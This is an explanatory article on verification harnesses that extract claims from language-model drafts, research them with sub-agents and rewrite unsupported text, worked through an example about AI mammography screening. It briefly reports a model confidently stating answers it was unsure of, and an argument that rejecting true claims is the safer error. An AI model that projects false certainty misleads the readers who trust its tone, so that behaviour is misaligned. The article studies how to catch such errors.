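# Verification harnesses for language models: checking claims with research agents and rewriting what cannot be verified

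## What a verification harness is and the errors it is meant to catch

A verification harness is software outside a language model that checks the model's output before a reader sees it. It looks for evidence on the factual statements in the output and edits the text so that it asserts no more than the evidence allows. The model itself is not retrained, so a builder can use a harness with a model that is available only through a commercial text interface.

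The work runs in five steps:

1. A language model writes a draft in answer to the user's request, and the harness holds it back.
2. An extraction step picks out the claims, meaning the statements that evidence could show to be true or false. Advice, greetings and matters of taste drop out. Since one sentence can carry several facts, many harnesses go on to split it into atomic claims, which state one fact each.
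3. A research sub-agent, which is a separate model run, takes one claim or a few, searches for evidence and reports back.
4. A verifier, either a model or a program, compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict: supported, contradicted or unverified.
5. A rewriter, again usually a model, edits the draft according to the verdicts. It keeps what the evidence supports and corrects what the evidence contradicts. An unverified claim it either deletes or hedges, which means adding a word or phrase such as "probably" that lowers the confidence of the sentence.

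Checking a formal proof doesn't require a web search, because a proof assistant such as Lean can determine whether the proof is valid. Prose about medicine or politics has no such checker, so the harness has to search for evidence, and sometimes there is little to find. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems that automate scientific research, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. A sub-agent trying to confirm a result from a system without seeds or traces may have no evidence to check, in which case it should return "unverified".

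Researchers assembled the five steps between 2022 and 2024. Models could already consult outside documents while writing, but this did not correct errors they had already written. RARR, which first circulated in 2022, searched for evidence on a finished draft and revised the draft where the two disagreed. Two methods followed in 2023: FActScore, which scores a text by the share of its atomic facts that a source supports, and Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions about its own draft. SAFE, released in 2024, runs repeated Google searches on each fact. FactCheck-GPT, which also issues corrections, and VeriScore, which skips unverifiable statements, appeared the same year. These tools mostly judged a claim from search snippets. DeepFact-Eval, the checker introduced in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), queries whole documents instead.

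### Why fluent drafts contain false statements

A language model chooses likely next words, and a wrong date can fit a sentence as well as the right one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, separates three causes of wrong answers: the model may lack access to the fact, it may ignore a reliable passage it was given, or an unsupported claim may remain in the final answer because nothing removes it. Better search helps with the first cause but does little for the second. A verification harness targets the third, and its searches can also partly compensate for the other two.

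Scoring adds to the problem. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that, over thousands of questions, the usual tests push models toward confident errors because they reward lucky guesses and give nothing for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If each wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

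Current models show the trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 5 "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure" in a surprising number of cases. This second finding is more of a problem for readers, who can judge the model's certainty only by the tone of the text.

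### Truth and faithfulness to a source

Testing whether a statement is true is different from testing whether it is faithful to a source. In Huang's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and someone asks who holds the office today. If the model copies the name from the passage, its answer is faithful but false. If it names the current holder, its answer is true, but the passage does not support it. If the question were instead who held the office according to the document, the old name would be the right answer.

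This matters to a builder because the easiest check compares each sentence with the source it cites, which would pass the old name and skip every sentence without a citation. Huang and colleagues argue in *DeepFact* that such checks confuse support from one text with support from the scientific literature, when the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A harness meant to check truth therefore has to search beyond the draft's own sources. Faithfulness to the source is still the right test when the claim is about what a document says, as in "the minutes name Jones as chair".

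### How often current models get facts wrong

Published error rates measure different things. OpenAI tests factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures, whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the particular error that the user flagged. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's launch announcement that September gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not specify which measure the figures follow. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the card omits even the number of test items.

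Forlini found that OpenAI changed the 4.2% figure to 2% within hours of publication and restored it by the next day. A draft that quoted 2% on the evening of 3 September would have matched OpenAI's page but been out of date a day later. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for ordinary text. OpenAI chose these conversations because they provoke errors, and it expects the true rate in everyday use to be much lower.

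A model can be cautious about answering and still get many of its answers wrong. On Anthropic's multilingual test, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's system card. It gave answers to the other 44.8%, so about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The test is deliberately hard, and the same model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions.

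Error rates also differ greatly depending on whether one counts claims or responses. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations* reports that 0.8% of claims from GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Longer texts are more likely to contain an error. If 0.8% of claims were false and the errors were independent, a text of 100 claims would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but it is still optimistic to expect a long report to contain no false statements.

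The most worrying figure comes from long reports. To build a benchmark called DeepFact-Bench, Huang and colleagues collected reports written by "deep research" systems, AI agents that search the web and write up what they find, and had specialists label individual sentences. The test set has 621 claims, and the team planted errors in 120 of them. Of the other 501, 27.0% were unsupported.

More than a quarter of the sampled claims were unsupported, but this figure does not measure the share of false sentences in AI research reports. The team deliberately oversampled important and risky claims, where errors are likely and do more harm. "Unsupported" also covers both claims that the evidence contradicted and claims on which it was inconclusive, and one bad part was enough to fail a whole sentence. The figure still matters because readers of such a report are most likely to act on the important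 and risky claims.

### An example draft

Suppose a user asks about AI in breast cancer screening and a model writes this:

> A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. AI cut cancers between screenings by 12%. It reduced reading workload by two thirds. Women in the trial preferred it.

The invented draft describes a real trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). They randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancer.

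The first sentence is supported. Gommers and colleagues report both percentages, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts behind them, 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. The totals include cancers found at screening and those diagnosed between screenings, so "80.5% of cancers" means 80.5% of detected cancers.

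The second sentence gives the right number but overstates the evidence for it. Interval cancers, those found between screenings, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, which is the source of the 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The trial did show that AI was not inferior under its design, which allowed the AI group's rate to be up to 20% worse. The draft's "AI cut cancers" presents a difference that may be due to chance as an effect of AI. A check against a single source could easily miss this, because ecancer writes of "a 12% reduction in interval cancer diagnosis for the AI arm". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites the same 12% but marks it as nonsignificant.

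The third sentence is wrong. Interim results published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023 showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, not two thirds, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. A sub-agent that read only the abstract of the 2026 paper would learn that workload fell but not by how much, so it would have no grounds for rejecting the draft's figure. It has to find an earlier publication from the same trial.

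Suppose a search finds no evidence either way about the women's preference. A model might write the sentence partly because it would be ordinary in a summary of a medical trial.

### False alarms and missed errors

The verifier makes two kinds of mistakes: false alarms, where it flags a correct claim as wrong or unsupported, and missed errors, where it accepts a false claim. In the mammography draft, rejecting the 80.5% would be a false alarm and accepting "two thirds" would be a missed error. Flagging the sentence about preference would also be a false alarm if the women did prefer AI but nobody had published the fact, even though the verifier would have judged the available evidence correctly.

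Two rates summarise a verifier's performance over many claims. Flag precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and error recall is the share of wrong claims that are flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. A verifier that flags 80 of the false claims and 45 of the 900 true ones has an error recall of 80% and a flag precision of 64% (80 out of 125). Published tables need careful reading because many papers compute precision and recall for the claims a verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues do this in *DeepFact*, so their precision figure is the share of accepted claims that were correctly accepted.

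Flag precision also depends on the draft's error rate. If the same verifier checks 1,000 claims from a model that gets only 0.8% of them wrong, it still catches four in five false claims, or about 6 of 8, and still flags 5% of the true ones, or about 50. Flag precision falls to roughly 11%, so a rewriter that acted on every flag would mostly change sentences that were right.

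## Extracting the claims to be checked

If the extraction step misses a false statement, that statement reaches the reader unchecked. Extraction involves selecting the sentences that contain something checkable, resolving ambiguous wording, splitting the sentences into claims, and adding the context each claim needs to stand alone.

Splitting a text into atomic claims goes back to FActScore, a scoring method from 2023. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), FActScore gives a language model eight examples of sentences broken into single facts and asks it to break down new sentences the same way. It was tested on prompts for biographies, which suit the method because they consist largely of dates, jobs and places, and these mean the same thing in isolation. Comparisons and causal explanations often change meaning when taken out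 of context, so later methods added steps to deal with this.

### How Claimify works

Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, is useful to study because it gives most of these operations a separate prompt (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*). A program first splits an answer into sentences. A language model then takes each sentence through three stages, with the user's question and the neighbouring sentences as context.

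1. **Selection.** The model drops sentences with nothing to check, such as advice and speculation. It trims mixed sentences. From one about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and removes the adjective.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. If a text credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B", each company may have made both advances or only one. The model may choose a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Here it could do so if the context showed that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use.
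3. **Decomposition.** The model splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts the context it has added in brackets. If the question was about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark what the model inferred, which is less reliable than what the sentence stated.

The first two stages run three times per sentence, and a sentence moves on only if at least two of the runs pass it.

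When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear part. One such sentence cited CNN on the merits of solar power and added that solar could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now". The context didn't include the current year, and it was unclear whether the forecast came from CNN or the writer. Dropping the sentence is reasonable when scoring a text, since a wrong guess about its meaning would distort the score. In a verification harness, however, the sentence would stay in the draft unchecked. A builder could mark it as unverified, or ask the drafting model to rewrite it with a single meaning and then extract its claims again.

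### What Claimify gets right and what it misses

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a search-based chatbot. They ran every method on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One of the other methods, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Sentences without facts correctly skipped |
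|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

VeriScore rarely extracts an opinion, but it misses almost half of the checkable details. SAFE and DnD capture more of those details, but they also extract claims from nearly every piece of advice or opinion. Claimify best balances capturing checkable details with leaving out advice and opinions.

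Two of Claimify's figures are probably slightly too high. A language model judged whether each claim followed from the text. When Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand, they disagreed with the model on five, three of which it had wrongly accepted. The coverage test also left out about 9% of the sentences, some because they were fragments or headings and others because Claimify had dropped them as ambiguous. The 87.6% coverage figure therefore does not account for the information lost when Claimify drops sentences.

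Whether a claim can stand alone is harder to judge just by reading it. The claim that "the court helped secure Bush's presidency" by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but any search will find the right one. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a search may turn up Smith's opposition to regulating AI and lead the verifier to reject a true statement.

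Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. They write a second version of each claim with all the available context, search separately for evidence on the two versions, and compare the results. Even Claimify, the best method in the comparison, often left out context that mattered. For about 11.5% of its claims, the two versions received different verdicts when the evidence came from Google. In another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. This can happen if the extractor shortens "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "an architect" and the search finds a designer of buildings with the same surname.

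### Atomic claims or whole sentences

Checking each atomic claim separately shows a rewriter which detail is wrong, while a verdict that a whole sentence is false shows only that it contains an error. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had several models write biographies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence false.

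Errors were also easier to detect in individual claims than in whole sentences. Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten further answers to each question and scored each claim or sentence by how well those answers agreed with it. The best AUROC was 0.80 for claims and 0.72 for sentences. AUROC is the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so the result is only indirect evidence about a harness that checks claims against outside sources.

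Checking whole sentences avoids splitting mistakes and keeps qualifiers. Whole sentences can also make better questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", which came from a sentence that also listed Ryan as a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The natural question, what Ryan's profession was, has several right answers besides the one in the claim, while the original sentence answers it completely. When the team turned statements into questions and tested whether a model answered them consistently, sentences did better than claims in most comparisons.

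It is also unclear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, then show that further splitting leads to "California exists". They therefore left atomicity out of their evaluation.

Splitting a text too finely makes verification less accurate as well as slower. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) compared splitting methods by how well a verifier performed on the resulting claims. It measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and scored 65.5%, while the paper's own trained splitter produced 8.1 and scored 71.8%. Some of FActScore's extra claims were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

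The scoring rule may be one reason. For single sentences and short passages, Magomere and colleagues count the text as supported only if every claim in it is supported. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence split into two claims would then fail about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Split into 11 claims, roughly the number FActScore's prompt produced from single sentences, it would fail about 43% of the time (1 − 0.95¹¹).

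Too little splitting lets unsupported text pass, because a search on a long passage mostly finds support for the true parts. Lu and colleagues trained a method that decides when to stop splitting based on whether the verifier becomes more confident. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, it produced only 1.7 claims per text and scored 65.9%. On long Copilot answers, the verifier recognised just 8% of the unsupported ones with this method, against 50% with Magomere and colleagues' own, finer splitter. With the finer splitter, however, the verifier also rejected about 39% of the supported answers.

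Lu and colleagues got better results from their method in their own tests, which used shorter claims built from biographies. The method raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that different verifiers do best with claims of different sizes, and that one was most confident when a claim held two facts. All of their verifiers had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so newer models may be less sensitive to claim size. Still, a builder should test a few sizes with the verifier that the harness will use.

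### Why studies disagree about splitting

Some earlier studies found that splitting claims improves verification, and others found that it doesn't. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, trace much of the disagreement to the evidence that accompanies each claim. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators labelled each claim and marked the passages relevant to it. A model then judged the original rumours under different conditions.

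The model's macro-F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.63 when it was given the annotators' labels and the matching passages for each small claim. It rose to only 0.59, a gain that could be due to chance, when it was given the same labels but the full evidence for the rumour was repeated after every small claim. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking collection with no labels or matched passages for the small claims, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

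The improved score of 0.63 is an upper limit because it relied on human verdicts for the small claims. When a model supplied those verdicts, the score was 0.60 with matched passages and 0.43 with repeated evidence. Matched passages without any verdicts scored 0.55, slightly worse than not splitting. So splitting is worthwhile if each claim gets its own search and a fairly reliable verdict. A harness that reuses the results of one search for every claim may do better to check the whole sentence.

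I expect most harnesses to work best when each claim contains one fact, or two or three facts that only make sense together, and is stored with its original sentence. The verifier can then use the claim to focus its search and the sentence to recover any qualifier lost in extraction.

### Claims without a citation

Many claims without a citation still have a source elsewhere in the text, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. To deal with this, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reports written by AI research agents, sorts claims into six types.

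| Type | Where the support is | Does DEER check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the sentence itself | Yes |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | A citation in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | None needed: the sentence recaps the report | No |
| E | None needed: common knowledge or the report's own reasoning | No |
| F | No source can be found | No |

For claims of types B and C, DEER uses back-tracking. A model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations. In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence attributes the increase in efficiency to layers of different semiconductors but has no citation, so DEER checks it against the same source.

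In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had their own citation. Back-tracking raised the share that DEER could check to about 91%. The model sometimes chooses the wrong earlier sentence, and its precision was 0.71 on 131 claims. Han and colleagues point out that this rarely causes a false claim to pass, because the inherited source must still support it. However, a wrong source can cause a false alarm on a correct claim.

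Both percentages exclude type F, which DEER never checks. DEER's example of type F is a sentence saying that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. DEER can skip such claims because it tests how well a report uses its sources. A harness meant to check whether claims are true should send them to a research sub-agent, since nothing in the draft supports them. Type E also needs care, because a popular misconception can easily be mistaken for common knowledge. When Han and colleagues sorted claims with GPT-5-mini, which they chose for its low cost, the F1 score was only 68% across the six types and 79% for the simpler decision of whether to check a claim at all.

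Some claims can't be checked against reference documents. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a harness that checks medical answers against European heart guidelines. Its extraction step tags each claim as either a guideline fact or a detail about the patient. Without the tag, the verifier might flag a patient's correct age as unsupported, because no guideline can confirm it. A harness could instead compare such details with the user's question, where they should have come from.

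### How extraction fails

The most serious extraction failure is missing a claim. Annotators working with Han and colleagues listed 728 claims in two reports. GPT-5-mini captured 90.7% of them in the setting the team adopted, and GPT-5.2 captured 96.3% in its best setting. If errors were spread evenly across the claims, even a perfect verifier would catch only about 91% of the errors when relying on GPT-5-mini's extraction.

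Checking the extracted claims by hand won't reveal this problem, because the missed claims aren't among them. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports an audit of 500 claims from AI-written memos on 30 companies. All 500 kept the intended meaning, 96% had the right boundaries and 91% had the right type. Those are good results, though the manuscript still has placeholders for some figures from a separate audit. To count the missed claims, someone has to read the draft and list its claims independently, as Han and colleagues' annotators did.

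Hedged statements are especially easy to miss. Claimify's selection stage treats many sentences with "could" or "may" as speculation and drops them. That is right for "this could revolutionize transplantation", but it could also drop a false claim, such as that a drug "may" cause liver damage when trials have ruled it out. Masimov and colleagues tell their drafting model not to hedge at all, because errors in hedged language can get past the verifier. This makes checking easier, but the draft sounds more certain than it should until the rewriter has finished.

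In other cases the extractor changes the meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a model that dropped the attribution from a statement that Einstein recognized that light travels at a constant speed, leaving only a claim about light. That did little harm because the physics is correct, but the same mistake with "the minister said that crime had fallen" would send a sub-agent to check crime figures when the draft had only reported a speech. The extractor can also lose relations between facts. Given a passage crediting Google's policy on employees' free projects with the creation of Gmail, a model extracted the claims that the policy had led to popular products and that Gmail was a popular product. Both could be true even if the policy had nothing to do with Gmail.

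Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this with an extra step before splitting, in which the model lists the relations that the claims must preserve, including cause, comparison, attribution and negation.

An extractor can also correct an error without reporting it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor replaces it with the correct date of birth, the verifier finds support, the claim passes, and the false version stays in the draft. If an extractor instead adds a detail of its own, the verifier may reject something the draft never asserted. A harness can catch both problems by comparing each extracted claim with its source sentence before any search begins. This comparison should test only whether the sentence makes the claim, not whether the claim is true.

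Treating an opinion as a fact is usually less harmful, but it wastes searches and can damage the text. If the extractor turns "the iconic American flag" into the claim that the flag is iconic, the verifier may return "unverified", and the rewriter may then hedge or delete a harmless adjective.

### The claims in the mammography draft

All four sentences of the draft about the Swedish screening trial contain something checkable. The later sentences need context from the first, because "it" has to become AI-supported screening and the figures have to refer to this trial. A careful extraction would give six claims, with the added context in brackets:

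| Sentence in the draft | Extracted claims |
|---|---|
| First | A Swedish trial [of AI in breast cancer screening] included about 106,000 women. |
| | [In this trial] radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. |
| Second | [In this trial] cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI [than without it]. |
| | AI caused this reduction. |
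| Third | [In this trial] AI reduced reading workload by two thirds. |
| Fourth | Women in the trial preferred AI-supported screening [to standard screening]. |

The extractor keeps the two detection rates in one claim because the sentence compares them. If it separated them and dropped the context, a sub-agent could confirm each percentage from a different study, and the comparison would pass unchecked.

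The second sentence, "AI cut cancers between screenings by 12%", is the hardest because "cut" makes it a causal claim as well as a numerical one. If the extractor kept only the number, the sub-agent would confirm the 12% and the verifier would return "supported", missing the sentence's only error. Listing the causal claim separately makes the sub-agent check whether the trial showed that AI had an effect, and it will find that the difference was not statistically significant.

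The extractor should not add that uncertainty itself, because the draft doesn't mention it. Writing "12%, not statistically significant" would correct the draft, just as the extractor that fixed the date of birth did. It should keep the overconfident wording so that the sub-agent can test it. The sub-agent also needs an instruction to report the margin of error for any measured effect, even when the claim contains only one number.

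## Researching each claim and reaching a verdict

Ordinary code can do some checks without a language model, such as testing whether a link opens, whether a quotation appears on the cited page, whether a paper came out in the year the draft gives, and whether a sum adds up. A harness should run these checks first, because code gives the same answer every time and a programmer can trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it. A model checking a quotation may misread the page, or report that the page contains the quotation only because it appeared in the model's training data.

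Arithmetic can expose an error before any search. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written report in which training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took 2,788M GPU hours (one GPU hour is one processor running for one hour) and cost about $5.6 million. A human annotator accepted the statement, but dividing the cost by the hours gives about $0.002 per GPU hour, while the cost estimate was based on a rate of $2. The developers had reported 2.788M hours, so the report's figure was a thousand times too high.

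A claim can pass such checks and still be false. To test fact-checkers, Huang and colleagues took a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil and swapped the two papers it cited, crediting each with the other's finding. Both papers exist, so a program that only looked up the references would pass the sentence. A true claim can also fail a check because the page has moved, the website blocks automated visitors, or the quotation differs only in its punctuation. A failed check is therefore a reason to search, and the sub-agent's instructions should include which check failed.

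Code can also test the verifier's output. Gao (2026), in *Build your own content fact checker with gpt-oss-120B, Cerebras, and Parallel*, gives a small program that prompts a model for a verdict in a fixed format and records "uncertain" if the reply can't be parsed. The program doesn't test whether the links in the reply were among the search results. Such a test would probably catch a Mayo Clinic URL in one of the printed verdicts that appears to be cut off.

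### The research loop

Most claims need a search. SAFE, the 2024 method, set the pattern for many later checkers. For each atomic fact, a model writes a Google query, reads the results and writes further queries before deciding whether the results support the fact. The model reads only snippets, the short extracts that Google returns for each page.

Snippets work well for simple facts. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) writes two queries per claim and sends them to several search engines. Using GPT-5.2, it correctly labelled 92.7% of the claims in 50 answers to real-world questions. In one demonstration, the answer stated that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, which any snippet with both densities would show to be wrong. The answer itself gave the densities as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, so even a program that compared the two numbers could have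 caught the contradiction.

The evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a long document, and no single snippet contains it. DeepFact-Eval, the agent that Huang and colleagues built for such reports, therefore works with whole documents:

1. The agent reads the full report to work out what the claim refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different angles.
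3. It runs the queries on Google, and a cheaper model summarises each document.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, asking for details that matter to the claim but may be missing from the summary.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, it returns to step 2 for a second and final round. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

The follow-up questions matter most when a claim is nearly right. A study of 245 people learning languages on Duolingo found that persistence was one of several factors associated with better listening scores. Huang and colleagues altered a sentence about the study to say that persistence was the primary factor and that motivation and age had little influence. A summary that mentioned only the link between persistence and listening would seem to support both versions. To reject the altered one, the agent has to ask what the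 study found about the other factors.

The number of rounds also needs a limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes early agents that searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and others that kept searching after they had found enough. If a sub-agent reaches its limit without an answer, the verdict should be "unverified".

### Instructing and dividing up the research

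Anthropic built its system to write reports, but a verification harness can divide its work in the same way. A lead agent plans the research and creates sub-agents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent decides whether to create more sub-agents. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one sub-agent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

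Anthropic's remedy was to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the workload claim in the mammography draft, a harness might ask a sub-agent to find how much radiologists' reading workload fell in the trial, checking all of the trial's publications, including interim ones. It might also tell the sub-agent to return the figure with the passage that contains it and to leave the detection rates to another sub-agent. Anthropic also tells its agents to begin with short, broad queries, since long, specific ones often return few results. For simple fact-finding, it suggests one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls (single searches or page requests). Testers noticed that early agents tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank highly in searches) over academic papers. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

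The fact-checking agent that Wang and colleagues built can do much more searching than DeepFact-Eval. It divides a report into segments, picks out the important statements in each one, and can then search and open web pages for up to 30 turns. It uses the whole segment and the original research question as context when it judges each statement as right, wrong or unknown. For every verdict, it returns a link, an excerpt and its reasoning. The excerpt is particularly useful in a harness because code can confirm that it appears on the linked page.

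Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73%, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as the same answer. Wang and colleagues then had an expert recheck 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2, and the expert sided with the agent in 70% of them. This is encouraging, though a reviewer using an AI model may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. The prompt would need changing for use in a harness, because it includes an instruction to skip less central sentences.

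StepFun, a Chinese AI company, splits the work further, with separate agents for extracting claims, planning, verifying, replanning and reporting (*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2025). The planner decides what type of source each claim needs before the search begins, and the replanner revises the plan as results come in. StepFun used this workflow to produce training examples for a research model. Before keeping an example, it had another model test whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. A harness could add the same test, because a sub-agent can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

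### Rules for the three verdicts

A verifier needs written rules, or it will treat similar evidence differently across claims. The following rules are adapted from the definitions Huang and colleagues gave their annotators.

| Verdict | When to return it |
|---|---|
| Supported | Reliable evidence covers every part of the claim, any inference from it is valid, and no equally credible source contradicts it. |
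| Contradicted | A reliable source is incompatible with some part of the claim, and no equally strong source supports that part. |
| Unverified | The search found nothing relevant, supported only part of the claim, or found a conflict that it couldn't resolve. |

If a harness needs one verdict for a sentence with several claims, a single contradicted claim makes the sentence contradicted. If no claim is contradicted, a single unverified claim makes the sentence unverified. The harness should still keep each claim's verdict for the rewriter.

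Statements that are only partly confirmed are easy to mislabel. Wang and colleagues describe a statement that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines and had since begun mass production at 5 nanometres. Their agent confirmed the first part and found no reliable source for the second. It returned "wrong", citing a rule that a statement mixing accurate and inaccurate content is wrong, even though it hadn't shown that any part was inaccurate. Under the rules above, the verdict would be "unverified".

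Systems also differ in how they handle conflicting sources. Fang and Mackenzie's system has only two labels, "factual" and "not factual", and tends to choose the second. They argue that this is the safer mistake because accepting a fabrication does more harm than rejecting a true claim. The checker in Vinod's *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) instead returns "not enough information" when web sources contradict the document it started from.

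The second approach suits a harness better because a rewriter will act on the verdict. Fang and Mackenzie report that their system flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6's claim that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection. The system had found that the answer depends on the disease and the vaccine. A rewriter given only "not factual" might replace the claim with its opposite, which would also be wrong for some diseases. The verifier should pass on the reason for the conflict along with the verdict.

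How much evidence a claim needs depends partly on how one reads it. Wang and colleagues' agent returned "unknown" for the statement that AI-based triage is effective at identifying people with life-threatening conditions who hadn't planned to seek care. It had found individual successes but also evidence that such tools vary widely. Wang and colleagues considered this verdict too strict. Their view is reasonable if "is effective" means the tools can work, but a reader choosing a tool would probably take it to mean they usually work.

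### When a source agrees but the claim is wrong

A cited page can contain what the draft attributes to it and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues found such a case in a report. It said that some researchers propose training dedicated reward models (models that score other models' output) to evaluate long texts. The cited paper says this and credits earlier work, and DeepFact-Eval returned "supported". A human expert then opened the earlier work and found that it had used existing language models as judges and trained no reward model. When a page reports someone else's finding, the sub-agent should follow the reference to the original.

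Sources also go out of date. SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, labels as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, based on a study that found no increase. DeepFact-Eval reached a different verdict because newer studies with longer follow-up reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. Those studies count a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so they cast doubt on the claim without clearly contradicting it. "Unverified" is probably the best verdict, but a check against the original study alone would return "supported".

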